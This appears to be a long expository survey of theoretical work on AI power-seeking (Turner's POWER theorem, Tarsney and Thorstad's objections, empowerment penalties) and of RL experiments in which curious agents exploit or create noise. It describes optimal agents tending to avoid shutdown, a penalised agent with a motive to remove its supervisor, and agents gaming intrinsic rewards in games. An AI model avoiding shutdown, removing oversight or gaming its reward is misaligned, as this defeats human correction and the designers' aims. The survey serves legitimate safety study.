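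Most arguments that AI systems will seek power are about power as a means to other goals. They rest on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue some of the same things, such as survival and resources, because these are useful for a wide range of goals. If that is right, removing an empowerment reward would not remove power-seeking.

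### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the greatest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

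POWER and empowerment rank the devices in the room in the same order. Suppose each of the four outcomes has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent has to operate the device at every step. Then POWER is 0.8 for the reliable lever, 0.68 for the worn one, and 0.5 for both the random button and the stuck lever. An agent that can't control the outcome gets the average reward, whether the outcome changes constantly or never changes.

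Empowerment and POWER can disagree in other cases too. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment keeps changing depending on whether the agent looks an odd or an even number of steps ahead. In other examples, two states have the same empowerment although one offers more control over what happens along the way. POWER has neither problem, but it depends on which reward functions go into the average.

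The theorem compares two actions available to an optimal agent. It assumes that the first action leads to options that include a copy of everything the second offers, where a copy means the same pattern of possible paths through different states. It also assumes that the agent can reach either set of options only by committing to it now. Under these assumptions, for any reward function, across every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, the first action is the better choice in at least as many shuffles as the second.

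In a simple example, an agent reaches a fork in a corridor. Going left switches it off for good, and going right leads to a room with two spots where it can settle. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three final states (off and the two spots) in six ways. An agent that cares about the long run goes right in four of them. It goes left only in the two where being off has the highest reward, and in each of those, swapping that reward with the reward of either spot would send it right.

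Turner and colleagues also prove a version that applies to more environments, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend to end up where there are more states, or cycles of states, to settle into. They tend to avoid shutdown because it is usually a single state they can't leave. In *Pac-Man*, most reward functions favour dodging the ghosts, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score. The proofs guarantee these tendencies for at least half of the shuffles, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later raised the figure to at least three quarters in the original paper's main example.

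Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents tend not to break a vase straight away, because doing so only removes options. An agent that seeks power as a means to other goals therefore has some reason to keep things intact, at least until it has a use for the pieces.

Optimal agents don't necessarily seek POWER. In one environment in the paper's appendix, one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet when rewards are random, the second route is optimal two thirds of the time.

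The theorems cover optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe, whereas trained agents are rarely optimal and rarely see everything. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 thesis containing the same results, extends the theory to learned policies. The authors only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from anyone else.

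### Objections from Tarsney and Thorstad

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly supports the claim that they will. He drops Turner's assumption that agents maximise a sum of rewards over time, and considers any agent that maximises expected utility. In his simplest definition, an agent has more power when it can choose from a strictly larger set of lotteries over final outcomes. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. If that position expands its choices in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

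Real choices usually make some options available and remove others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what a random agent will do. His proof uses two kinds of power over, for example, ten possible outcomes. With the first kind, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. With the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

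An agent that would accept any outcome except one prefers the first kind, which guarantees an acceptable outcome, while the second leaves a 1/12 chance of the bad one. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second kind, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome, compared with 1/9 for the first. Which kind is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goals.

Tarsney's result has an important exception. Whatever its goals, an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as it could from any other position. So his argument is least reassuring about an agent with a good chance of near-total control, and most reassuring about one among many others of similar strength, where seizing power is risky and takes a lot of resources. He also notes that agents don't always have to compete for power. If friends ordering a pizza would each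 go along with anyone else's suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is much more sceptical, mainly because he thinks arguments for catastrophe need a far stronger claim than the theorems provide. Money would help with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, anyone who argues that AI would permanently disempower humanity has to show that it would want power enough to accept that result. A tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't show this. Neither does a tendency to seek power in Turner's sense, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would also want to be in a good position to do it.

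He then tries to use the theorem to undermine the argument about shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in, which would give us an easy way to make agents safe. Someone could object that a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, but this objection abandons the counting of states that the argument about shutdown depended on.

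Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little from shuffled reward functions about how a real agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but that hardly means he came close to being a robber.

This objection seems right. The theorem counts reward functions and doesn't model training, so it can't give the probability that training will produce a reward function that favours power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that this may be hard. However, the objection doesn't show that power-seeking is unlikely. Thorstad's optimism comes from a separate claim, that capable systems trained on reasonable data will learn reasonable values, and people who worry about AI risk tend to dispute that claim.

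Much of this debate does not apply to an agent whose reward is empowerment. Power is its goal, so we don't have to guess whether unknown goals would make power useful to it. Such an agent could even choose Dreamland. If it could choose freely among a thousand states there and tell them apart, its empowerment would be about 10 bits, and it would go in unless it expected more empowerment outside.

### Do universal agents maximise empowerment?

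Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) try to connect the two motives in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They argue that an ideal agent such as AIXI seeks power partly for its own sake, as a direct consequence of maximising empowerment, and not only because power helps it get reward.

Variational empowerment is an estimate, which researchers use because exact empowerment is too expensive to compute in large environments. The usual method comes from Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They train a second model, the decoder, to look at where the agent started and where it ended up and to guess which actions it took in between. For any given way of choosing actions,

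estimate = mutual information − average error of the decoder

where the error is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. The estimate can't exceed the true value, and the two are equal when the decoder is perfect.

Hayashi and Takahashi apply this to Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Write π* for the optimal policy and ζ for Self-AIXI's prediction of its own behaviour. Their argument has four steps:

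1. They add a penalty, λ × KL( π* ‖ ζ ), to Self-AIXI's objective. Setting λ to zero gives back the original agent.
2. They treat π* as the true distribution over past actions and ζ as the decoder, so that variational empowerment equals empowerment minus the sum of these divergences.
3. Under suitable assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, and the divergence goes to zero.
4. They conclude that variational empowerment has reached its maximum, and that AIXI is therefore an agent that maximises empowerment.

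The last step doesn't follow. When the divergence vanishes, the estimate becomes accurate, but the true value can still be small. In a cell with no working controls, a perfect decoder would give the correct estimate of 0 bits. Step 4 maximizes over decoders, whereas an agent that seeks empowerment has to pick the states where the true value is high.

A simple counterexample has two rooms. One contains the reliable lever and gives no reward. The other has no controls and gives a reward of 1 at every step. Once AIXI has learned this, it goes to the second room and stays there. Self-AIXI learns to do the same, so the divergence goes to zero even though the agent stays in the room with the least empowerment.

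Step 2 is also doubtful. A decoder infers past actions from their result, so its distribution over actions generally differs from that of a policy, which chooses actions before the result exists. Salge and colleagues also stress that the action distribution that achieves the channel capacity is not the one an empowered agent follows. If an optimal policy always takes the same action in a given situation, its actions there have no entropy, so their mutual information with any other variable is zero.

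The paper's definition of outcomes has another problem. It measures the information that actions share with the agent's later history, which includes the actions themselves. Taken literally, this means every action sequence can be recovered perfectly from the history, so empowerment is at its maximum everywhere and gives the agent no reason to prefer any state. Salge and colleagues warn of this result for an agent that can sense all its own past actions.

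Hayashi and Takahashi also say that maximising reward often requires an agent to seek out states where it has more control. That may well be true, but it is again an argument for power as a means. In their other example, an agent chooses between two regions that give the same short-term reward, one of which offers more control. An agent with an empowerment bonus would choose that region because the bonus rewards control. AIXI has no such bonus, so the example doesn't show what AIXI would do.

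The paper contains no experiments and describes its results as mainly conceptual. Its argument doesn't establish that curiosity alone could make an AI scientist seek power, though the suggestion is interesting.

### Penalising empowerment

If rewarding empowerment makes an agent seek control, one might hope that penalising it would make an agent leave things alone. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, considered this as a way to prevent side effects. Their example is a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Even if the robot never means to use the water there, it would be better if the robot weren't in a position to spill it. So the designer might use

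reward = task reward − β × empowerment

The paper explains why this wouldn't quite work. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control what happens, not how much the outcome matters. If an agent can press a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes, the choice of whether to press it counts as one bit, the same as the choice of whether to turn on a desk lamp.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If someone in the room writes down everything the agent does, the agent's actions completely determine what goes in the notebook, so its empowerment is as high as it can be. An agent penalised for empowerment would then have a reason to get rid of the note-taker, which is a problem if the note-taker is there to supervise it.

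The third counterexample concerns a vase. While the vase is whole, the agent is penalized for having the option to break it. Breaking the vase removes that option, so if the option is worth one bit, the agent avoids a penalty of β at every later step by breaking the vase now. A penalty meant to make the agent less disruptive would therefore give it a reason to destroy the vase.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) argues that maximising empowerment would encourage an agent to avoid irreversible side effects, but also to interfere with changes that people or natural processes would have caused. One compromise is to penalise only reductions in empowerment, compared with some baseline. That removes the motive for smashing the vase, but it would still miss some side effects. An agent that broke a vase and unlocked a cupboard might have as many options as before,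 so it would receive no penalty for breaking the vase.

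## Game and maze experiments in which curious agents exploited or made noise

Three papers from 2018 supplied most of the early evidence on whether agents seek out noise when trained with rewards for surprise. Their agents were small neural networks that each learned one game or one type of maze from screen images, so the results show how these rewards affect fairly simple learners.

All three papers test some version of the prediction-error curiosity that Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017. Their agent predicts only the features of the scene that help identify its last action. An inverse model finds these features by learning to predict the action from two successive frames, and a forward model predicts what the features will be next. The agent's reward is the forward model's squared error.

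### Curious agents in ordinary games

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues ran this kind of agent in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two simulated robot tasks, and a 3D maze with and without a television. In most of them the agent received no task reward. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because an agent that knows when it dies can get a high score in some games just by trying to stay alive. Without the signal, dying only sent the agent back to the start of the game. The agents learned to avoid dying anyway, because they had seen the start so often that they could predict almost everything there and earned very little reward from it.

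These agents did surprisingly well. With the inverse model's features, they outscored random play in 36 of the 48 Atari games (75%). With features from a network whose random weights never changed, they did so in 70% of the games. (A caption in the paper's appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period.) In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

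Burda and colleagues think curiosity can raise an agent's score because game designers arrange their games so that players who look for new things also make progress. In *Breakout*, for instance, each brick the ball knocks out leaves a more complicated pattern, and losing all the lives brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times. But in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random play.

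The study by Burda and colleagues is the main evidence against the idea that curious agents inevitably get stuck on noise. They report that they did not observe this problem in their experiments on games. One likely reason is that the games contained little noise. Most Atari games are deterministic, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) notes, so a good enough model could eventually predict them.

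The game score is also a poor way to detect noise-seeking. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a post on the same experiments, describes a curious agent that played *Bowling* better than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. The post attributes this to the agent's attraction to the scoreboard, which flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike. If so, the agent earned its points as a side effect of seeking an unpredictable display.

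A clearer example comes from *Bank Heist*, in which the player drives a getaway car around mazes, robs banks, and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. The banks move whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) report that a curious agent in published videos of the game kept driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither where the banks would reappear nor when the dynamite would go off. Sometimes a bank reappeared on top of the car, which added to the score. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained such an agent themselves, the share of the maze it covered dropped sharply as its score rose.

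This agent was making noise. The banks would have stayed where they were if the car had stayed in the maze, and no researcher had added anything to the game to attract the agent. Yet anyone judging the agent by its score would have considered it a success for curiosity. A later prediction-error agent, in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), scored badly at *Bank Heist*. So the 75% figure shows that curiosity often goes along with a better score, but not how many of the agents got that score by exploring.

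In *Pong*, the curious agent's rallies against the game's built-in opponent got longer while its score levelled off, because the agent was keeping the ball in play instead of trying to win. Burda and colleagues then had curious agents control both paddles. The rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the emulator (the program that runs the old game on a modern computer), which started cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agents' actions.

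The broken emulator is better described as a side effect of the agent's long rallies than as something the agent sought for the sake of surprise. Long rallies already earned it a reward, and it happened to reach a limit in the emulator, which made the colours change randomly. Those changes would be hard to predict, but nothing in the study suggests that the agent was aiming for them, and its learned behaviour collapsed when they began.

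### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues saw no noise problem in the games, so they built an environment that would produce one. They added a television to their nine-room maze, where curiosity had typically led the agent to the goal every time, and gave the agent an action that switched the channel at random. The agent still got a task reward for reaching the goal, in addition to its reward for prediction errors.

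The television drastically slowed learning, both for agents that used the inverse model's features and for those that used random ones. But when the experiment ran long enough, the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. Later accounts tend to leave this out. For example, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, describe the agent in this experiment as learning to switch channels forever instead of moving, a stronger result than the original paper reports.

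The paper doesn't explain the eventual successes. Perhaps an agent that occasionally reached the goal by chance got enough task reward there to outweigh the reward from the television. The experiment shows that easily available noise can delay success at a task for a long time but doesn't always prevent it.

In an earlier test, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of their agent's view of the *Doom* maze with white noise. The agent still got a perfect score from a starting room 270 steps from the goal. A version that predicted raw pixels did far worse, although it had solved the same task without the noise.

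The two tests differ in whether the agent's actions produce the noise. The white noise did not help the inverse model guess the agent's last action, so the model could ignore it. But a sudden new picture on the television is strong evidence that the agent has just changed the channel.

Burda and colleagues state in their introduction that if the agent itself is the source of randomness in the environment, it can reward itself without making any actual progress. Their demonstration made this about as easy as possible, since they supplied both a television and a dedicated action for operating it.

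### Sticky actions and random network distillation

Agents sometimes exploit noise that researchers added for a different purpose. Since most Atari games are deterministic, an agent can do well by memorising one long sequence of button presses. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* introduced "sticky actions" to make the games less predictable. At every step, the game has some probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Burda and colleagues set this probability to 0.25 in the third of the 2018 papers, on random network distillation.

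One of their agents used a prediction-error reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player collects keys and avoids traps in a dungeon whose first level has 24 rooms. At the end of training, the agent was moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary of a room, one more step might or might not carry the character into the next one, and because of the sticky actions the agent couldn't know which would happen.

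A little algebra suggests why the agent would choose that spot. Suppose that with probability p the character crosses into the next room, and that otherwise it stays where it is. If D is the distance between the features of the two possible images, the best prediction still leaves an expected error of

expected squared error = p(1 − p) × D²

With p = 0.25, this is about 0.19 × D². The probability of a repeated action is the same everywhere, but D depends on where the character is. In the middle of a room, a repeated action moves the character slightly and leaves the rest of the screen unchanged, so D is small. At the boundary, the entire picture changes, so D is large.

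The agent found a place where a little randomness in its controls made a big difference to what happened next. Its surroundings were much less predictable there than if it had stayed in the middle of the room. The agent didn't create the randomness, and the researchers hadn't put it there as bait. This behavior falls somewhere between being drawn to noise and making it.

Curiosity also lowered the agent's score. It averaged 400 points, while an agent rewarded only with the game's points averaged 2,497. A later comparison in *Curiosity in Hindsight* supports the explanation. Another prediction-error agent hardly explored *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions but explored it well without them.

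The remedy that Burda and colleagues proposed, random network distillation, changes the question that the agent has to answer. It uses two neural networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change. It turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x), which have no particular meaning. The second, the predictor, sees the same image and learns to produce the same numbers. Its error is the reward:

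reward = ‖predictor(x) − f(x)‖²

A neural network usually makes smaller errors on images that resemble the ones it has trained on, so the error should be large in a new room and shrink as the agent returns to it. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new examples of the other digit fell as the training set included more examples of that digit.

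Random network distillation should avoid the trap at the room boundary because its predictor doesn't have to predict the future. A repeated action may still determine which room the character ends up in, but the predictor runs only after that room is on the screen. Each image has exactly one correct output, and after enough visits the predictor will be close to it for both rooms. Strictly speaking, this makes the method a novelty reward, even though it uses a prediction error.

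The comparison between the two rewards was unusually clean. To create the prediction-error agent, Burda and colleagues kept everything else about their method and only changed the predictor's job, so that it had to predict the random features of the next image from the current image and the action. They tested six games in which points are hard to find:

| Game | Game points only | Prediction error added | Random network distillation added | Average human |
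|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The new reward made a very large difference in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*, Burda and colleagues also saw behaviour like the oscillation between rooms. But in *Venture*, ordinary prediction error worked nearly as well as the new method and far better than no curiosity, despite the noise from sticky actions. All six games had this noise, so its effect must depend on whether a game has a place where the agent can use it to produce large errors.

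Agents using random network distillation consistently found more than half the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* even when they received no points from the game, and with points the best agent often found 22 of the 24. But *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several exploration rewards under the same conditions and found that success in *Montezuma's Revenge* was a poor guide to performance in other hard games. In five of the six hard games it considered, the rewards did about as well as a simple method that sometimes picks a random action, and they typically lowered performance on easier games.

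OpenAI also overstated the method's robustness by calling it "immune" to the noisy-TV problem. The method removes randomness from the prediction, but a button that shows many different pictures can still supply novelty, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that such a button trapped the agent. Naive curiosity remained a problem too, and in 2025 Hou and colleagues still described agents that get stuck at unlearnable noise.

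### Dancing with skulls

The agents that used random network distillation behaved differently, in a way Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents did similar things in *Pitfall!*.

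Burda and colleagues suggest this may have to do with how rare such moments are. An agent needs some skill to jump over a skull, so it has seen few images of that situation compared with safe places, and the predictor still makes errors there. Their record of the reward during one game fits this explanation, since many of the spikes came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

Another part of the design probably made danger less of a deterrent. Burda and colleagues let the novelty reward keep accumulating after a lost game, although losing ended the count of the game's own points. They justify this with the example of a player, Alice, who tries a difficult jump to reach what she suspects is a secret room. If failing meant that she would never see anything new again, she might be too cautious to try, but she only has to replay the beginning. The agents found more rooms when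 they trained this way.

This behaviour suggests that a reward for unusual situations can encourage near-disasters, because a competent agent is rarely in danger. It isn't a case of noise-seeking, since the skull may move quite predictably and a method designed to ignore randomness did not prevent the behaviour. The habit does little harm here only because the game restarts.

These agents were also poor at long-range planning. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to open two locked doors at the end. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player must leave two easier doors shut to save keys for the final two. The agents rarely stumbled on this strategy, and Burda and colleagues conclude that this kind of exploration is beyond the method. An agent that can't save two keys for later is unlikely to build a source of noise in several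 steps, even if it would be rewarded for doing so. The absence of more elaborate noise-making in 2018 is therefore weak evidence of what more capable agents would do.

### Firing at the walls

Savinov and colleagues found an agent making noise with a gadget that came with its environment, DeepMind Lab, which simulates 3D mazes from the agent's viewpoint. The maze's layout and wall textures changed at the start of every episode. The agent had two minutes to reach a goal as many times as it could, earning 10 points each time. Eight of the simulator's nine standard actions move or turn the agent, and the ninth fires the gadget, which was of no use in this task.

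Videos of the agent with prediction-error curiosity showed that it had learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. The researchers had kept the standard set of actions, as in earlier work, and had not been looking for one that would cause trouble.

Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the gadget as a laser-like science fiction device that the agent used to tag the walls. They point out that the result of tagging a wall is predictable in theory. In practice, predicting it seems to require a better grasp of the simulator's physics than the agent had. The gadget therefore differs from the television, because an agent with a better model might learn what a shot looks like and stop getting reward from it.

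Savinov and colleagues then removed the task reward and measured exploration by dividing the maze into a grid and counting the cells the agent visited. They ran each agent 30 times. They repeated the experiment without the fire action to test whether firing alone caused the problem.

| Agent | Coverage with fire action | Coverage without fire action |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 191 | 217 |
| Prediction-error curiosity | 72 | 87 |
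| Savinov and colleagues' method | 475 | 492 |
| Agent rewarded directly for coverage | 796 | 795 |

The plain agent used PPO, a common learning algorithm. With no reward, it had nothing to learn and moved more or less at random. The curious agent covered well under half as much ground as the plain agent. Its coverage rose early in training and then declined, so a slow start does not explain the gap.

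Removing the gadget raised the curious agent's coverage by only 15, while the plain agent's rose by 26, so the gap between them grew from 119 to 130. Firing was the curious agent's most striking behavior, but it can't have been the main reason for its poor exploration, because coverage didn't recover when firing became impossible.

After watching more videos, Savinov and colleagues suggest that the agent tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures. Close to such a wall, a small movement changes most of what the agent sees, which makes the next image hard to predict. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits another of their results. In a *Doom* maze that stayed the same in every episode, an agent driven by prediction error eventually reached the goal about as reliably as one using their method, though it took at least twice as long. An agent can learn what the walls of a fixed maze look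 like, but in DeepMind Lab it sees new combinations of textures each episode.

An agent that stares at wallpaper doesn't make its surroundings less predictable, because the surprise comes from its own changing view combined with its limited model. Firing does make something happen, and it uses up ammunition, but it had no serious consequences in this maze. The two behaviours look quite different to an observer, but both earn reward in much the same way.

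### Reward for places that take effort to reach

The method in the third row of the table is the reachability bonus. Its starting point is that a new channel on the television is only one button press away from the old one, so the agent shouldn't get much credit for seeing it. An observation counts as new only if the agent would need more than a few steps to reach it from anything it remembers. At each step, the method works as follows:

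1. A neural network turns the current view into a list of 512 numbers.
2. A second network, the comparator, compares this list with each view in the agent's memory. It gives a score near 1 if the agent could probably get from one view to the other within five steps, and near 0 if it probably couldn't.
3. The method takes the 90th percentile of these scores as the overall familiarity C. Savinov and colleagues would have preferred the highest score in theory, but a single mistake by the comparator could throw it off.
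4. The agent receives the bonus α(β − C), where α sets the scale and β is 0.5.
5. If the bonus is above zero, the view goes into memory. The memory holds 200 views, and when it is full, each new one replaces an old one at random. The agent starts again with an empty memory in the next episode.

Savinov and colleagues trained the two networks on recordings of an agent moving around. They labelled a pair of views "reachable" if the views were within five steps of each other and "not reachable" if they were much further apart. The gap between the two groups made the examples easier to tell apart.

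In DeepMind Lab, α was 0.03. A view just around an unexplored corner, with a familiarity score near 0, added about 0.015 to the agent's reward. A thoroughly familiar view, with a score near 1, subtracted about 0.015, so running in circles lowered the total. Because the familiarity score is a 90th percentile, a place can still give a bonus after one visit, and stops only once roughly a tenth of the memory consists of views from nearby. An agent that keeps firing at a wall may collect a few bonuses at first, but the resulting views soon fill enough of its memory that further shots earn nothing.

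The reachability bonus also helped with the task itself. In a harder version of the maze, where the agent never started in the same room as the goal, the agent with no curiosity scored 8.6 points. The agent with prediction-error curiosity did slightly better, scoring 11.2 despite its habit of firing. The reachability bonus raised the score to 24.7, or to 40.5 if the networks kept training on the agent's own recent experience.

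In a supplement to the paper, Savinov and colleagues added a television of their own. It covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view. In one version it showed static that changed constantly. In another, the static changed only when the agent used a special action, and in a third, the same action brought up a random picture of an animal from a set of 3, 10 or 30. Here are the scores in the harder maze:

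| Agent | No television | Constant static | Static on demand | 3 pictures | 30 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Prediction-error curiosity | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Reachability bonus | 24.7 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 7.4 |
| Reachability bonus, with continued training | 40.5 | 26.0 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 16.8 |

Prediction-error curiosity helped the agent modestly when there was no television, but with one in view, the curious agent did worse than an agent without curiosity. In the easier maze, the agent without curiosity also fell from 27.0 points to 11.6 with constant static. It had no intrinsic reward that could draw it to the screen, so attraction to noise cannot explain every drop in this experiment. The television hid a quarter of the agent's view, and that alone may have made the maze much harder to learn.

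The reachability bonus kept its lead in every version, but its score fell as the number of pictures grew. The score of the agent with continued training dropped much more with static on demand than with constant static. A large supply of unfamiliar images seems to make the comparator less reliable at classifying them all as one step away.

Savinov and colleagues also tried two DeepMind Lab tasks with frequent task rewards, keeping the same bonus weights. In the first, where the agent collected keys and opened doors, the agent with prediction-error curiosity scored 20.9 and the agent without a bonus scored 22.8. In the second, where the agent collected good objects and avoided bad ones, the scores were 9.39 and 9.41. So curiosity did little harm when task rewards were frequent. But designers mostly add curiosity to tasks where those rewards are rare, and in such tasks the agent repeatedly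 fired its gadget at the walls.

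## Tests of curiosity signals that discount noise

An agent that keeps firing at walls, or keeps driving in and out of a maze, does so because its prediction error there never falls to zero. The obvious repair is to reward only the part of the error that learning can remove. The trouble is that the agent sees only the total. Mavor-Parker and colleagues split a model's average squared error into three parts:

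expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Prediction error can come from noise, bias or variance. Noise is randomness in the outcome. Bias is the error a model would make however much data it had, for instance because it is too simple. Variance comes from having seen too little data, so it shrinks as the agent learns. A curious agent should look for variance, but a large error could also come from noise or bias.

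### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network with two outputs. For each pixel s of the next image, one output is a prediction m and the other is an estimate v of how far off that prediction will be, measured as a squared error. Training minimises

loss = (s − m)² / 2v + (λ/2) log v

The network can lower the first term on an unpredictable pixel by raising v, but the second term makes a large v costly. The agent's reward, averaged over the pixels, is

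reward = (s − m)² − η × v

If a pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random, the best prediction m is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. With λ = 1, training pushes v to 0.25 as well, so the reward is zero when η = 1. In an unexplored room, m is wrong but v should still be small, so the agent earns a reward.

The settings made some of these agents discount error much more heavily than the idea of subtracting the noise suggests. Two of the games used η = 2, which gives the random pixel a reward of −0.25, so an agent that has learned the noise level has a reason to avoid the noise. The maze experiments used λ = 0.1, for which the loss is lowest when v is ten times the squared error, and replaced negative rewards with zero.

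The first test of the method used pairs of handwritten digits, with no agent involved. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Ordinary prediction error stayed much higher for the random pairs, while the new reward became about equal for both kinds of pair.

The mazes had four or six rooms, and one action did nothing except fill about half of the next observation with random values. With this noise, an agent with ordinary prediction-error curiosity visited far fewer different states during training, while the noise-subtracting agent visited almost as many as it did without the noise.

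They then added an action to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. The agents trained on intrinsic reward alone, and the researchers measured their game scores. Noise subtraction beat ordinary prediction error, Pathak and colleagues' inverse-model features and random network distillation when the photographs were present. Inverse-model features and random network distillation did better than noise subtraction without them. Noise subtraction worked directly on pixels in these games, which are a weak basis for curiosity.

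The *Bank Heist* result is the most relevant here because nobody had added noise to the game. Mavor-Parker and colleagues combined noise subtraction with the inverse-model features and ran the agent three times. The car stopped repeatedly resetting the banks and covered more of the maze, though it scored poorly. Changing the reward stopped the agent from making noise, which is good evidence that the original reward had caused the behaviour.

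### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Learning progress offers a way to ignore noise without estimating how much there is. Hou and colleagues turn this idea into a method called learning progress monitoring, which works as follows:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. The agent records the logarithm of its mean squared error.
2. At regular intervals, the dynamics model trains on the agent's stored experience.
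3. A second network, the error model, learns to predict how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update.
4. The reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new one.

Because the errors are measured on a logarithmic scale, halving an error earns the same reward whether it falls from 100 to 50 or from 0.02 to 0.01. An agent could therefore earn as much by improving predictions that are already good as by fixing bad ones.

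A simpler design would compare the old and current dynamics models on the latest observation. Hou and colleagues show that this can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. Using the expected old error avoids this. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but their proof doesn't rule out a larger reward for a smaller gain.

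On the digit pairs, the rewards for predictable and random pairs both reached zero after about 150 training steps. With noise subtraction, this took about 400 steps, and the random pairs received higher rewards in the meantime.

The next test used a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 reachable states. One version had no noise, one had a wall of constantly changing static, and one showed the agent a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. Over ten runs, the learning-progress agent visited an average of 1,434 states with the static and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other agent in either version. Without noise, an agent with a novelty reward based on travel time between observations visited slightly more states than the learning-progress agent, 1,276 against about 1,269.

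Hou and colleagues also used a simulated car in a valley, with an added control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent reached:

| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise on demand | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
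| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Novelty by travel time | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Novelty by a learned distance | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress monitoring lost the least coverage when noise was added, but four of the other methods explored more without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because there were only five runs and its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points. Some of each drop is probably not due to attraction to the noise, because an agent that touched the extra control by accident lost a step of driving.

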